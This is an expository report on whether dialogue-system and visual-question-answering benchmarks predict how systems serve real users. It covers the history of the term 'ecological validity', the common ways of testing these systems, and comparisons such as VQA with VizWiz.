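# Ecological validity of dialogue-system benchmarks: do artificial tests predict how systems serve real users?

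## What ecological validity means and how dialogue systems are tested

A dialogue system is a program that people use by speaking or typing in ordinary language. Examples include telephone information lines, voice assistants on phones and chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Ecological validity, a term from psychology, concerns whether benchmark results also hold when people use the system for their own purposes.

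A test can be very different from real use. The benchmark dialog-bAbI contains restaurant bookings that a program wrote from templates, with no real person who wanted a table. In one of them, the user asks for a table for eight at a moderately priced British restaurant in Rome. After the system looks for options, the user changes the party to six, the city to Bombay, the food to Italian and the price range to expensive, one message at a time. By contrast, a blind person who photographs something nearby and asks a program to read out the label has a reason for asking, chooses the words without help, and is stuck if the answer is wrong. Both cases come from de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning's *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (2020), a critique of the benchmarks of its day.

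External validity is the degree to which a finding holds outside the study that produced it. Ecological validity, one kind of external validity, is the degree to which a finding holds in the naturally occurring situations that the researchers want to learn about. If a chatbot for tenants does well with one group of paid students and equally well with another, the result has some external validity. It has ecological validity only if the chatbot also does well with tenants who have a real problem, such as a leak.

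### A term with two meanings

The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined the term in the 1940s with a narrower meaning. He studied how people use cues they can perceive to infer things they can't. In *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience*, Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) give the example of guessing a stranger's age from only their hair, skin, posture and clothes. The ecological validity of grey hair as a cue to age is the correlation, across a large number of people, between how grey their hair is and how old they are.

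Brunswik worried that experiments get these correlations wrong. In the rat experiments of the time, food might always be on the right, so direction predicted food perfectly. Few cues outside the laboratory are that reliable. His remedy was "representative design", in which researchers sample the situations in an experiment as carefully as they sample the subjects. *Representative Design* (Hammond, 1998) describes studies that failed to do this. Psychologists would ask up to several hundred people to judge a single person's character, then draw conclusions about how well people judge others in general. A benchmark with ten thousand dialogues from one set of templates has much the same flaw.

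By the 1970s psychologists were using the term more broadly, for whether laboratory findings hold outside the laboratory. Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, credits the change to Martin Orne. *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* (2020), a second paper by the Holleman group, shows that this broader sense had several versions. Ulric Neisser warned in 1976 that an experiment may differ from everyday life in ways that make its results irrelevant. Urie Bronfenbrenner asked in 1977 whether the participants' surroundings have the properties that the investigator assumes. On Bronfenbrenner's version, a laboratory room works well for studying how children react to a strange situation but poorly for studying how they behave at home.

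Hammond thought the broad sense was a corruption because it confused the relation between a cue and an object, which the term had named, with representative design. Hammond also called the "real world", which people often invoked when using the term this way, "an absurd concept", because those who appeal to it never have to name the conditions they want to generalise to. *Reasons to Replace Term Ecological Validity* (Pinson, Janowski and Gross, 2025) reviewed 118 engineering papers with the term in the title or abstract. In 44 of them the term did not appear in the body, and another 37 used it without defining it. The paper recommends dropping the term, mainly because it confuses realism, a feature of a method, with validity, a feature of results, and so encourages the belief that a more realistic test must be more valid.

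Others are less critical of the change in meaning. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that ideas evolve and that such a change is not in itself a fault, and Kihlstrom regards both senses as legitimate. Hammond has clearly lost the argument about the word, but the complaint about vagueness still applies to dialogue research, where ecological validity is often defined by resemblance. Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, describe it as how far a system, experiment or metric is true to reality. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) similarly describes it as how far a benchmark reflects the complexity of actual use. Resemblance is a reason to expect that a test will predict well, but it doesn't guarantee that, and a crude test may also predict well.

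This report therefore uses ecological validity in the broad sense, in which a finding is valid if it predicts what happens when particular people, with particular needs, use the system in a particular setting. Brunswik's narrow sense also fits benchmarks. A score is a cue that a buyer can see, while the quality of service that customers will get is something the buyer can't see yet. The ecological validity of the score is the correlation between the two across a number of systems, just as the ecological validity of grey hair as a cue to age is its correlation with age.

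### Ways of testing, from cheap to expensive

The cheapest way to test a dialogue system is with a fixed set of questions and an answer key. Every system gets the same questions, and anyone can rerun the test. But no user takes part, so nobody asks a follow-up question or misreads an answer. The questions also usually include all the details that matter, which real users may leave out.

Scoring one turn at a time keeps some of the conversation. The tester cuts off a recorded dialogue after one of the user's messages, gives the system everything up to that point, and scores its next reply, often by comparing it with the reply in the recording. All systems face the same history, so their scores can be compared directly. But a system that would have asked a confusing question in its second turn never has to deal with the confused answer in the third. Scoring by shared wording is also a weak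 method, since a good reply may have few words in common with the recorded one. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) cites an early check in which automatic metrics correlated with human judgments at less than 0.15. Many researchers now use a large language model (LLM), the kind of model that underlies current chatbots, to grade the replies. One such grader, G-Eval, reached a correlation of 0.51 with human judgments, though on summaries and not on dialogues. Even perfect agreement with human ratings would not show that highly rated dialogues are the ones that lead to a sale or a solved problem, a question that dialogue evaluation has left out, according to the same paper.

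A simulated user is a program, now usually an LLM, that gets a goal and plays the customer until the conversation ends. This lets developers test whole conversations, including the consequences of the system's own mistakes, and repeat the same goal as often as the budget allows. However, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, object that most such benchmarks assume an idealised user, while real users are ambiguous, uncooperative and apt to change their minds. They built a benchmark with less ideal user behaviour, and none of the 19 LLMs they tested had an overall success rate above 40%. This is good evidence that difficult users are harder to serve, but it doesn't establish the success rate with real customers, since the real mix of easy and difficult users may be quite different.

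*Sim4IA-Bench* (2025) describes two ways to check a simulator. Researchers can compare its messages and success rates with those of people, or they can test whether it reproduces an expected pattern of performance across a set of systems. A simulator could pass only one of these checks. For example, it might write messages unlike those of real users but still rank the systems in the right order.

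Wizard-of-Oz collection gathers material for tests by having a hidden person play the machine. Developers need conversations with a system to build it, but they can't record any until it exists. So the user types a request, and the hidden "wizard" turns it into, say, a database query and returns the result. Ideally the user believes that a machine is answering, because people adjust their language to their listener. Researchers get requests in users' own words and decide what the simulated machine can do, but the collections tend to be small. Most of the careful early ones held tens to hundreds of utterances, according to de Vries and colleagues. A wizard is also slower than a machine and understands more, so the recordings probably contain too few of the breakdowns that a real system would cause.

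In tests with recruited participants, researchers ask or pay people to use the working system, usually with a scripted goal such as finding a train to Leeds on Friday, or on Saturday if there isn't one. Because the researchers wrote the goal, they know whether the system met it, and they can give the same goal to every participant and use it to test every system. But the participants don't need to go to Leeds, so they may accept the wrong train or persist where a traveller would have hung up. They may also copy the wording of the instructions, an effect that researchers call priming.

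Live use involves the intended users, people with the need the system is meant to serve, but researchers have nearly no control over the conditions. Two systems get different users with different problems, so a difference in success may come from the users. Success is also hard to score because there is usually no record of what each user wanted. The company that runs the system gets logs as a by-product, but outsiders rarely get them because of customers' privacy and the data's commercial value.

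User ratings only partly show how well a system serves its users. *MonitrLLM* (2026) reports a two-week pilot in which 26 college students submitted 206 reports on their own ChatGPT conversations. Each report included the transcript, what the student had wanted and how the conversation turned out. Average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5, although 23.1% of the tasks failed. The sample was small and included only students, but the satisfaction scores alone would not have revealed this failure rate.

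### Level, ranking and failures

Test results can transfer to real use in three ways, and one can hold without the others. The level transfers if a system's test score is close to its success rate with real users, such as 80% in both. The ranking transfers if the test puts several systems in the same order as real use does. The failures transfer if systems go wrong in the test in the same ways as they do with real users.

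The table uses invented figures for three systems that handle simple and complicated requests. For each kind of request, each system performs exactly as well in the test as in real use. Only the mix of requests differs, with simple ones making up 80% of the test but 30% of real use.

| System | Success on simple requests | Success on complicated requests | Test score | Success in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
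| A | 90% | 60% | 84% | 69% |
| B | 80% | 50% | 74% | 59% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 62% | 42% |

System A scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84% on the test but 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 60% = 69% in real use. The test still ranks the three systems correctly, because A beats B and B beats C on both kinds of request, so no mix can change the order. A buyer who wants the best of the three can therefore rely on the test, but it would mislead a buyer who needs a system that succeeds at least 80% of the time. The test would rank the systems wrongly if we added a system D that gets every simple request right but only 30% of the complicated ones. D would come first on the test with 86% and third in real use with 51%.

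According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), one of the usual conditions for a test score to estimate performance on new cases is that the test items are a random sample from the same population as those cases. This is Brunswik's point about sampling in another form. Rankings can still hold when that condition fails. The paper's main example is ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising what is in a picture. In 2019 Recht and colleagues rebuilt its test set by the original procedure, and models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures but kept their order. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt concludes that the main scientific product of benchmarks is rankings and not scores.

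The same essay warns against applying this reassurance to LLMs. They train on huge crawls of the web, so some have trained on more material like the test than others. When a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding a weak model can also change the order of the strongest ones.

The choice of grader can also raise or lower scores without changing their order much. In *K-Bench* (2026), three LLM judges scored 1,602 runs in which nine models worked on scientific requests. The judges ranked the runs in nearly the same order, but two of them each gave two models an average score of at least 8, while the third gave no model an average that high.

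The opposite can also happen, when two tests give similar scores but rank the systems differently. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, divide ecological validity into the content that goes into a model, the task and the context, and tested only the context. They put identical questions from nine benchmarks to seven systems through both the chat window that ordinary users see and the API, the channel by which other programs call a model. API scores were only 3.4 percentage points higher on average, but the correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.52. It was 0.11 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge where all seven systems scored roughly 92% to 96%, and 0.96 on a test of factual reliability where scores ran from about 12% to 63%. Small shifts in score change the order only of systems whose scores are close. The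 companies don't disclose whether the same version of a model runs behind both channels, so part of the gap may come from differences between model versions.

Failures get the least attention of the three, perhaps because an average hides them. Braggaar and colleagues take up the computer scientist Ehud Reiter's point that the worst case may matter more to users than the average one, since even a rare complete breakdown can make a system useless. Rare breakdowns are also easy to miss. If one conversation in 500 goes badly wrong, a test of 100 conversations has about an 82% chance of containing no such case, while a service with 10,000 conversations a day will produce about 20. A larger test would help only if the breakdown can occur in it. More test conversations of the same kind won't reveal a breakdown triggered by something that only a person with a real problem would think of typing.

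## What inspection of benchmarks found: invented language and invented tasks

The easiest way to check a benchmark is to read it. Without running any system, a researcher can look at where the words and tasks came from and compare them with what real users would plausibly say and want. In 2020, de Vries and colleagues sorted 22 benchmarks this way. They considered only systems that help with a concrete task, such as booking a flight or getting figures from a database, and left out chatbots meant to entertain. Systems at the time learned from example conversations and needed far more of them than careful Wizard-of-Oz studies could supply. De Vries and colleagues argued that researchers had met this need with material that was plentiful but less natural and less relevant to real use.

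### The ideal procedure and five departures from it

The critique starts from a four-step procedure for building a dialogue system:

1. Find people who need help with some task and who would be better served by a system that understands ordinary language than by the tools they already have.
2. Record them doing the task with a hidden wizard, and keep both their words and the commands or database queries that the wizard enters.
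3. Train a model to produce the wizard's commands from the users' words.
4. Let people from the same group use the model, and compare their satisfaction with what they get from an ordinary interface or a rival model.

The first step excludes a lot. If people can do a task quickly by clicking through a menu, a system that lets them do it in conversation fails this step, however well it understands them. The procedure is lenient about hiding the wizard. Researchers in the 1980s and 1990s took great care to do so, but de Vries and colleagues doubted that people in 2020 would believe such slow replies came from a machine, so they didn't count it as a departure if users knew about the wizard.

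They found that a large majority of recent academic projects did not follow the procedure, and they named five common departures.

| Departure | Benchmarks listed under it |
|---|---|
| Synthetic language | BabyAI, CLEVR, CFQ, GQA |
| Artificial task | GuessWhat, CerealBar, CoDraw, Room2Room |
| No work with prospective users | Visual Question Answering, Visual Dialog, Spider, SQuAD |
| Scripts and priming | MultiWOZ, ALFRED, CoSQL, SParC, AirDialogue, Overnight |
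| Single-turn interface | Advising, MS MARCO, Natural Questions, DuReader |

Visual Question Answering and the benchmarks listed with it collected questions from people who did not need the answers. In MultiWOZ and those listed with it, written instructions or other prompts limited what participants asked for and influenced how they phrased it. The questions in Natural Questions came from people who wanted the answers, but each person could ask only one question, with no follow-up.

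All three critics had helped build benchmarks on the list. De Vries worked on GuessWhat, Bahdanau on BabyAI and Manning on GQA. They admit that many benchmarks have several of these faults at once and that the effects are hard to separate.

### Language written by a program

BabyAI is a set of instructions for an agent in a small simulated world. A grammar (a set of rules for combining words) generates instructions such as "open the yellow door, then go to the key behind you". It can produce a huge number of instructions from only a few dozen words. BabyAI's designers still had to restrict the use of "and", "then" and "after you", because instructions with too many of these became unreadable.

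A program with looser rules generated CFQ, a set of questions about facts in a database. One question asks whether Patrick Scully's sibling married a certain person, influenced the art director, the director and the executive producer of a certain film, and also influenced another film-maker. Each part is clear, but it is hard to imagine anyone needing to know all five things at once, and most readers have to read the sentence twice. Designers who let a program write the language therefore have to choose between a narrow range of readable sentences and a wider range that includes many people can't read.

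Templates are another way to generate language. For CLEVR, a set of questions about pictures, the designers wrote sentence patterns with gaps, and a program filled them in. A pattern like "How many [colour] objects are there?" (an invented example) yields one question for every colour. The resulting sentences are readable, but they contain pronouns only where a designer included them, whereas people use pronouns often. Someone might ask a household robot to pick up some shoes and then bring "them" to the living room. Such references are even harder to generate in a conversation, where the shoes may have been mentioned several messages earlier.

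In the restaurant booking from dialog-bAbI, the user makes four changes, one message at a time. Three of the changes begin with "instead could it be", and the system answers each of the four with "sure is there anything else to update". The messages don't connect smoothly because the designers wrote the templates for each kind of message separately, as in most synthetic dialogue datasets. A person with four changes would probably put several of them in one message.

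Because the wording repeats, a program could handle most of these changes with one rule that replaces the old value with whatever follows "instead could it be". That rule would fail when a customer writes "my parents are coming after all", which changes the party size without using any of those words. We therefore can't tell from a high score on dialog-bAbI whether a system can handle changes of mind as people express them.

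### Tasks that nobody needs done

In other benchmarks people produced the language, but for a purpose that exists only in the test. In GuessWhat, one player sees a picture and asks yes-or-no questions to find out which object in it the other player has been given. In one game the player learns that the object isn't an animal, is white, isn't only in the right half of the picture, doesn't have the cat sitting in it and has words on it. Outside the game, anyone who wanted to know which object another person meant would simply ask, though the questions themselves are natural enough. In CerealBar, a leader who has a map tells a follower which cards to collect in a toy world. De Vries and colleagues rate both games low because they don't think people would choose to use such systems.

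Room2Room looks more practical. Its instructions guide a robot through 3D models of buildings to a randomly chosen spot. One tells the robot to go upstairs, pass a piano, go through an archway, turn right at the end of the hallway and wait by some moose antlers on the wall. The critics expect people to use household robots for jobs such as finding and picking up objects, with navigation as only one part. The owner would ask for the object and let the robot find the route. The critics offer no recordings of people with household robots to support this prediction. It seems right for a robot that knows the house, but a robot that has just arrived in an unfamiliar building might well need directions like these.

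A game can be a good setting if people already want things done in it. The critics suggest Minecraft, which has many players. They also concede more broadly that artificial tasks can be useful for working on new ideas about how machines learn. They object to incremental research that slightly raises the score on such a task, because nobody knows whether the gain will ever carry over to a real application.

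They draw three recommendations from this. The first is to design better tasks, either for platforms that already have many users, such as Minecraft and internet-connected household devices, or for new systems that could attract users, such as one that lets citizens query government statistics. The second is to start by making evaluation realistic, because realistic training data is expensive but a small realistic test set is affordable. Researchers could continue to train on artificial data. The third is to avoid starting new incremental projects on benchmarks with low ecological validity and to work on ideas that should hold beyond any one dataset.

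### How common invented tasks are in LLM benchmarks

The 2020 critique uses examples chosen to illustrate each problem, so it can't show how common the problems are. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) give some figures in *Measuring what Matters*, a review of the construct validity of LLM benchmarks. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. They started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences up to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, screening by an LLM to 522, and a check by human experts to 445. The 29 experts then answered a fixed list of questions about each article, including what kind of task it used.

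| Kind of task | Example | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Complete real-world task | Writing a database query from a question in ordinary language | Under 10% |
| Partly real task | Shopping requests from real people, carried out on a mock website | 32.3% |
| Representative task | Exam-style science questions | 36.9% |
| Constructed task | Questions about what the people in a fictional conversation believe | 40.7% |

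The shares overlap because one benchmark can contain several kinds of task. About 28.5% of the benchmarks contained only constructed tasks. The example of a complete real-world task is Dr.Spider, a variant of Spider, which the 2020 critique lists as built without involving prospective users. Turning questions into database queries is real work, but Spider's questions were made up by students who didn't need the answers. A single label can't show that a task is realistic in one respect and artificial in another.

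Synthetic language is still common too, although its source has changed. An LLM generated at least some of the items in 31.2% of the benchmarks. LLM text is more fluent than template text, so obvious oddities like those in dialog-bAbI's restaurant dialogue are probably rarer. But this fluency also makes inspection less useful, because requests that look fine one by one may together contain a mix of problems quite unlike the mix that real users have.

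Only 23 articles, about 5%, compared their results with those from a more realistic setting, for example by comparing scores on medical exam questions with results from supporting doctors in practice. The main text of the review gives this share as 31.2%, but the appendix shows that figure includes 119 cases where the expert judged the benchmark to be realistic already.

The figures on realism are rough. Two experts independently coded 46 of the articles, chosen at random, and agreed only 31.7% of the time on whether the task was ecologically valid, which the instructions explained as whether a person would really use a model in this way. That was the lowest agreement on any of the 30 questions, which averaged 68.1%. The true agreement may be higher, because the experts could choose more than one answer and partly matching answers seem to have counted as disagreement. Still, they agreed 95%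 of the time on whether the task looked like a plausible test of the ability in question. It seems much easier to agree that a test looks sensible than that it resembles real use, which supports Hammond's complaint that the term "ecological validity" is vague.

The review also covers LLM benchmarks of all kinds, not only those for dialogue systems. It leaves out tests that need audio and may miss tests that companies released without peer review. It is good evidence that invented tasks remained common in academic benchmarks up to 2024, but readers shouldn't rely heavily on the exact percentages.

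### Whether artificial tests mislead

Inspection can show that a test differs from real use, but not that its results fail to carry over to real use. De Vries and colleagues are careful about this and write mostly that findings "might not" be relevant or that their relevance is unclear. They cite no case in which systems did well on an artificial benchmark but badly with their intended users, apart from one comparison involving questions from blind people.

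Psychologists had already argued about the same problem. In the 1983 article *In Defense of External Invalidity*, Douglas Mook answered critics of laboratory research by arguing that many experiments are not meant to predict everyday life. Some test whether a theory correctly predicts what happens in the laboratory. Others show that something can happen, even if it rarely does. For example, if a booking system makes up a reservation number once in an artificial conversation, we know that it can do so, but not how often it would with customers.

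Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, went further and argued that resemblance to real life can make a test worse. Suppose a road is wet and we want to know whether it rained or somebody washed the road. The leaves at the top of a ten-metre tree look nothing like a road, but if they are wet, it probably rained. The streets of the next town look much more like the road, but they are weaker evidence because somebody may have washed them too.

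An invented request can expose a fault that a large sample of real conversations might not. Suppose a system always takes "them" to mean the last plural noun. That guess may often be right in everyday requests, but if asked to "take the keys off the shelves and put them in my bag", the system would try to put the shelves in the bag.

Chow also describes a kind of experiment to which this defence doesn't apply. Researchers test a fertiliser on a trial plot to learn what it will do on farms, so differences in soil or seed do matter. Benchmark scores are often used in the same way. A company that gives its customers system A because it beat system B on a benchmark needs some reason to think that the result will hold for those customers. Mook's argument justifies using BabyAI to study how machines learn to combine words, but not citing the same scores as evidence that one system will serve people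 better than another.

Resemblance to everyday life is a poor guide even for predictions. Berkowitz and Donnerstein (1982), in *External validity is more than skin deep*, argued that the meaning participants give to the situation and to their own actions matters more than whether the laboratory looks like everyday life. They added that only evidence can settle whether a particular result generalises. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, Craig Anderson and colleagues compared laboratory and field studies on 38 topics in 1999 and found a lot of agreement. This is a reason not to dismiss artificial tests outright, but it is weak evidence about benchmarks, because those studies measured the effects of things like anonymity on people, and nobody had tuned the participants to do well in the laboratory, as developers tune systems to do well on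 a benchmark.

Artificial tests can also show that other tests are too easy. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) gave models tasks in languages invented for the purpose. Models that had done well on established tests of reasoning and language understanding found these tasks difficult. The paper regards the ability to abstract from meaning as a necessary part of reasoning, so it rejects the explanation that the new tasks measure something unrelated. It concludes that at least some of the established benchmarks probably don't measure what they claim to. The paper doesn't recommend its own tasks as new benchmarks, and says that anyone who deploys an LLM should test it for the setting where people will use it.

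If users constantly need an ability, a bad result on a diagnostic test of it suggests that the system will fail them. A good result is much weaker evidence that the system will serve them well, since it may lack other abilities they need. A bad result is also weak evidence if something other than the missing ability could have caused it. For example, a system that gets CFQ's question about Patrick Scully's sibling wrong may have failed only because the sentence is so convoluted. Real users wouldn't write such a sentence, so the failure is little evidence of how the system would serve them.

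### What a language test should measure

The computational linguist David Schlangen defends constructed tasks on different grounds in *Dialogue Games for Benchmarking Language Understanding* (2023). He argues that test designers should begin with an account of the ability they want to measure, then explain why the task requires it. Designers of language-understanding benchmarks usually skip this step and rely on the intuition that answering questions about a text must require understanding. When models reach top scores, researchers add more and larger collections of questions.

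More realistic tasks wouldn't fix this. Schlangen imagines a household robot that helps its owner put together furniture, fetches tools, asks which drawer to look in and corrects the owner about a screw. The robot would be very useful, but Schlangen calls the scenario "a bad measurement instrument". The robot could fail because of its grip or eyesight, and the score wouldn't separate those failures from failures of language. Its builders would also make many choices specific to furniture assembly. Schlangen therefore proposes "dialogue games", constructed activities with a clear beginning and end in which players reach a set goal mainly through language. GuessWhat, which the 2020 critique lists as an artificial task, fits this definition.

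The proposal also responds to a critique in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji and colleagues, 2021), which, as Schlangen reports, objected to measuring understanding in the abstract with tasks that have no value outside the test. Such tests mix language ability with recall of facts about the world. A game designer can control how much the players need to know, so a failure is more likely to result from poor language ability.

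The two sides disagree less than it seems. De Vries and colleagues want to know whether a system helps people, while Schlangen wants to know which language abilities it has. Schlangen defines games broadly enough to include booking a train ticket, and regards play with human partners as the most informative way to evaluate a system. But a dialogue game score predicts how well a system serves users only if the ability it measures is what limits that service. Schlangen argues for the link between games and abilities but does not test the link between abilities and service.

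Schlangen also gives two reasons for caution. The first is the philosopher John Haugeland's objection to SHRDLU, a program from the early 1970s that conversed impressively about coloured blocks on a table. Haugeland argued that it did so only because its world contained nothing that called for real understanding, and that the blocks resembled a real playroom about as much as a paper plane resembles a duck. The second is that designers can misjudge which behaviour their own game will bring out. Schlangen's group designed MeetUp, a game in which two players in separate copies of a virtual building have to get to the same room, to make the players collaborate, but often one player simply stood still and answered the other's questions.

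### From training data to test data

In 2020, artificial data harmed both training and evaluation. A system trained on dialog-bAbI learned a kind of English that no customer uses, and researchers then tested it on more of the same English. Modern LLMs have largely removed the training problem, because a developer can build a working system by describing the task in a prompt and connecting the model to a booking database, without any training dialogues for that task.

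In *clem:todd*, Chalamalasetti, Hakimov and Schlangen (2025) tested systems of this kind with material from MultiWOZ, one of the benchmarks on the 2020 list. They took the written goals given to MultiWOZ participants, such as booking a table for four at a Chinese restaurant, and kept the 117 from the test set that ended in a restaurant, hotel or train booking. An LLM played a customer with one of these goals, and a prompted LLM system had 15 turns to meet it. A program then checked the result against the recorded outcome. The recorded conversations, the main product of the original collection, now served as a standard for comparison instead of training data.

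Benchmark designers in general now seem to expect that developers won't train models on their data. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 275 of the 441 benchmarks with data on this point, about 62%, provided only a test set. Some developers still train models further on conversations for a particular task, and the old criticism of training data still applies to them. For most others, the criticism now applies mainly to evaluation.

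That makes the second recommendation of de Vries and colleagues, to start with realistic tests, easier to follow than it was in 2020. Their procedure needed its second and third steps because a system couldn't work before it had learned from a wizard. A team can now often skip both and test a prompted system with a few dozen intended users straight away. The team still has to find those users and work out what each of them wanted. Many teams avoid that effort by having a program play the user, as in *clem:todd*, where both the customer's words and the customer's need are again artificial.

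## Comparing datasets: intended users and others, free requests and scripts

We can learn where a benchmark's words and tasks came from by reading it, but not how much difference their source made. To measure that difference, researchers can collect data for the same purpose in two ways, for example from people who need the system and from crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. They can then compare the wording, count how often each kind of request occurs, and check whether a model trained on one dataset works on the other.

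A large difference still doesn't prove that the two sets would rank systems differently, since real requests might be harder for every system alike. Settling that requires scores for several systems on both sets, which few of these comparisons include.

### Questions from sighted and blind people

In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) introduced a benchmark for programs that answer questions about pictures, with about 760,000 questions on 250,000 images. They named helping visually impaired people as a real-world use, but sighted crowd workers wrote the questions. The researchers told the workers that they had built a smart robot that could recognise objects, scenes and facial expressions, and asked them to stump it with a question that any human could easily answer. The team had also tried asking for questions that would be hard for a toddler or an alien. According to *Measuring Machine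 Intelligence Through Visual Question Answering* (2016), they chose the robot because it led to more varied and more difficult questions.

Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) presented VizWiz as an alternative in *VizWiz Grand Challenge*. The dataset contains questions from blind people, who used a phone app to photograph something, record a spoken question about it and get an answer from people elsewhere. In four years 11,045 users asked 72,205 questions, and the published version contains 31,173 of them. To score models, the researchers paid crowd workers to write ten new answers to each question.

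The two sets of questions are about the same length, but they are worded differently. In VizWiz, 27.88% of questions begin with an unusual first word, compared with 13.4% in VQA 2.0, a revised version of VQA. Some users began with "Hi" or "Please", and some recordings started late and cut off the beginning of the question. The most common question is "What is this?", which has far more possible answers than a question beginning with "How many" or "Is". Some users may have been polite because they knew that people would answer, so even these questions may differ from what blind people would ask a machine.

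Many of the photographs were also unusable, because users couldn't check whether a picture was too dark, out of focus or pointing at the wrong thing. In 28.63% of cases, at least half of the crowd workers' answers marked the question as unanswerable. One user asked what type of soup they had, but the picture wasn't clear enough to tell. This problem would rarely have come up in VQA, because the workers who wrote its questions could see the picture.

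Blind users also often needed text read out. De Vries and colleagues put the share of such questions at 21% and attribute the figure to the VizWiz project, but it isn't in Gurari and colleagues' paper. In *Towards VQA Models That Can Read*, Singh, Natarajan and colleagues (2019) credit "up to 21%" to an earlier study of the app. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2020) report a much higher share in *Vision Skills Needed to Answer Visual Questions*. Crowd workers labeled the 22,204 answerable VizWiz questions, and 45.33% needed text recognition. An earlier study of 1,000 questions had found only 17%, mainly because it put each question into a single category according to what the user wanted, while Zeng and colleagues counted every skill needed to answer it. For example, someone who asks what is in a tin wants to identify an object, but the answer may have to come from the label.

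All these figures indicate that reading is a major need of blind users, but Singh and colleagues describe questions about text as infrequent in the standard datasets. They responded with TextVQA, 45,336 questions from sighted people about photographs likely to contain text, such as those of billboards and traffic signs. This is a good use of an artificial test, because the researchers built a larger collection to study an ability that data from real users had shown to be neglected. However, blind people didn't take the photographs, so TextVQA covers their need to read better than it covers the conditions in which they need to do it.

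VizWiz isn't a perfect sample of blind people's needs either. Gurari and colleagues removed pictures that showed private information, including addressed mail, prescriptions and financial statements, which a blind person may well need read out. They suggest creating artificial questions to fill the gap.

We also can't tell from the comparison which difference in the collection mattered most. VizWiz users were blind, spoke their questions, took their own pictures and wanted the answers, and none of this was true of the VQA workers. A dataset of questions that sighted people had asked in a comparably natural setting would have helped to separate these causes, but *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) reports an unsuccessful search for one.

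### Moving models from one dataset to the other

Gurari and colleagues also tested how well models transfer between VQA 2.0 and VizWiz. An answer earns a third of a mark for each of the ten human answers it matches, up to a full mark. Three leading models trained on VQA 2.0 scored only about 14% on VizWiz. With training on VizWiz they reached about 47%, while people scored 75%. Models trained on VizWiz also did badly on VQA 2.0, scoring 22% to 32%.

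Much of this apparent failure has a simple cause. The models could only choose from the 3,000 most common answers in their training data, VQA 2.0, and those included only 824 of the 3,000 most common VizWiz answers. The models had also had little chance to learn when to say that a question was unanswerable.

When the researchers broke down the scores by type of answer, they classed 34.6% of the questions as unanswerable. One model's accuracy on these rose from 7% to 78% after further training on VizWiz. That added about 0.346 × 71 ≈ 25 percentage points to its overall score, or three quarters of its total gain of 33 points. On the largest group of questions, those whose answers were neither numbers nor yes or no, accuracy rose only from 14% to 28%. So the extra training mostly taught the model to recognise unanswerable questions. That is useful to a blind person, who can then take another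 picture, but it doesn't make the model much better at identifying what is in a picture.

Cao, Seelman and colleagues (2022), in *What's Different between Visual Question Answering for Machine "Understanding" Versus for Accessibility?*, asked whether progress on VQA 2.0 had also helped on VizWiz. They trained seven model designs from 2017 to 2021 separately for each dataset. As accuracy on VQA 2.0 rose from 65.2% to 71.6%, accuracy on VizWiz rose from about 43% to 48.8%. Accuracy was much lower on VizWiz, but designs that improved on the artificial questions also tended to improve on the real ones.

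Because VizWiz has much less training data, Cao and colleagues also trained the models on a sample of VQA 2.0 of the same size. Accuracy then rose from 43.8% to 62.4%, a gain of almost 19 points, compared with 5 or 6 on VizWiz. They suspect that designers had fitted their models too closely to the popular benchmark. That seems plausible, but other things may have contributed. The team trained most of the models on VizWiz with settings chosen for VQA 2.0. They also found that many of the apparent errors on VizWiz came from poor reference answers or the scoring method. The models remained particularly weak at reading text. Between the oldest and newest designs, the number of zero scores fell by 63% on questions that needed colour recognition, but by only 34% on those that needed text recognition.

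In Singh and colleagues' results, the model BAN scored 69.08% on VQA 2.0, slightly above the 68.71% of their own model, Pythia, but on VizWiz Pythia led with 54.72% to BAN's 51.40%. Because the gap on VQA 2.0 is so small, this reversal is only weak evidence that the two datasets rank models differently. It does suggest that a lead of less than half a point on VQA 2.0 was no reason to prefer a model for blind users.

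These scores are out of date, since current models write their own answers instead of picking from a list. But *ROSA* (2025) found that state-of-the-art multimodal models, which take both images and text, still had trouble with VizWiz questions when the text in the picture was sideways or otherwise wrongly oriented. A method based on rotating the picture consistently improved their answers. VQA 2.0 remained the most popular dataset for comparing models that answer questions about images, according to *Acknowledging Focus Ambiguity in Visual Questions* (2025).

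### Questions written to order and questions from search logs

Datasets of questions about text and databases differ in a similar way. For SQuAD, paid workers wrote questions about Wikipedia articles. For Spider, 11 computer science students wrote 20 to 50 questions for each of 200 databases, with instructions to cover a range of patterns in SQL, the language of database queries. Natural Questions contains questions from Google's search logs.

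People who write questions about an article they have just read know that it contains the answer and may borrow its words, while people who type a question into a search engine don't know how the answer is worded or whether one exists. De Vries and colleagues noticed a similar effect in Spider, where some questions are almost literal translations of a database query and even include its column names. One is a request for the names of customers "who bought product "food" at least once", wording that a shop manager would be unlikely to use.

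The effect can spread from one dataset to another. CoSQL, a set of conversations about databases, used queries from Spider to prompt its participants. One prompt was a query for the earliest date on which anyone had made a claim, and the participant soon asked, "When was the earliest claim made?" Participants had been told to explore the database, but they often just reworded the prompt.

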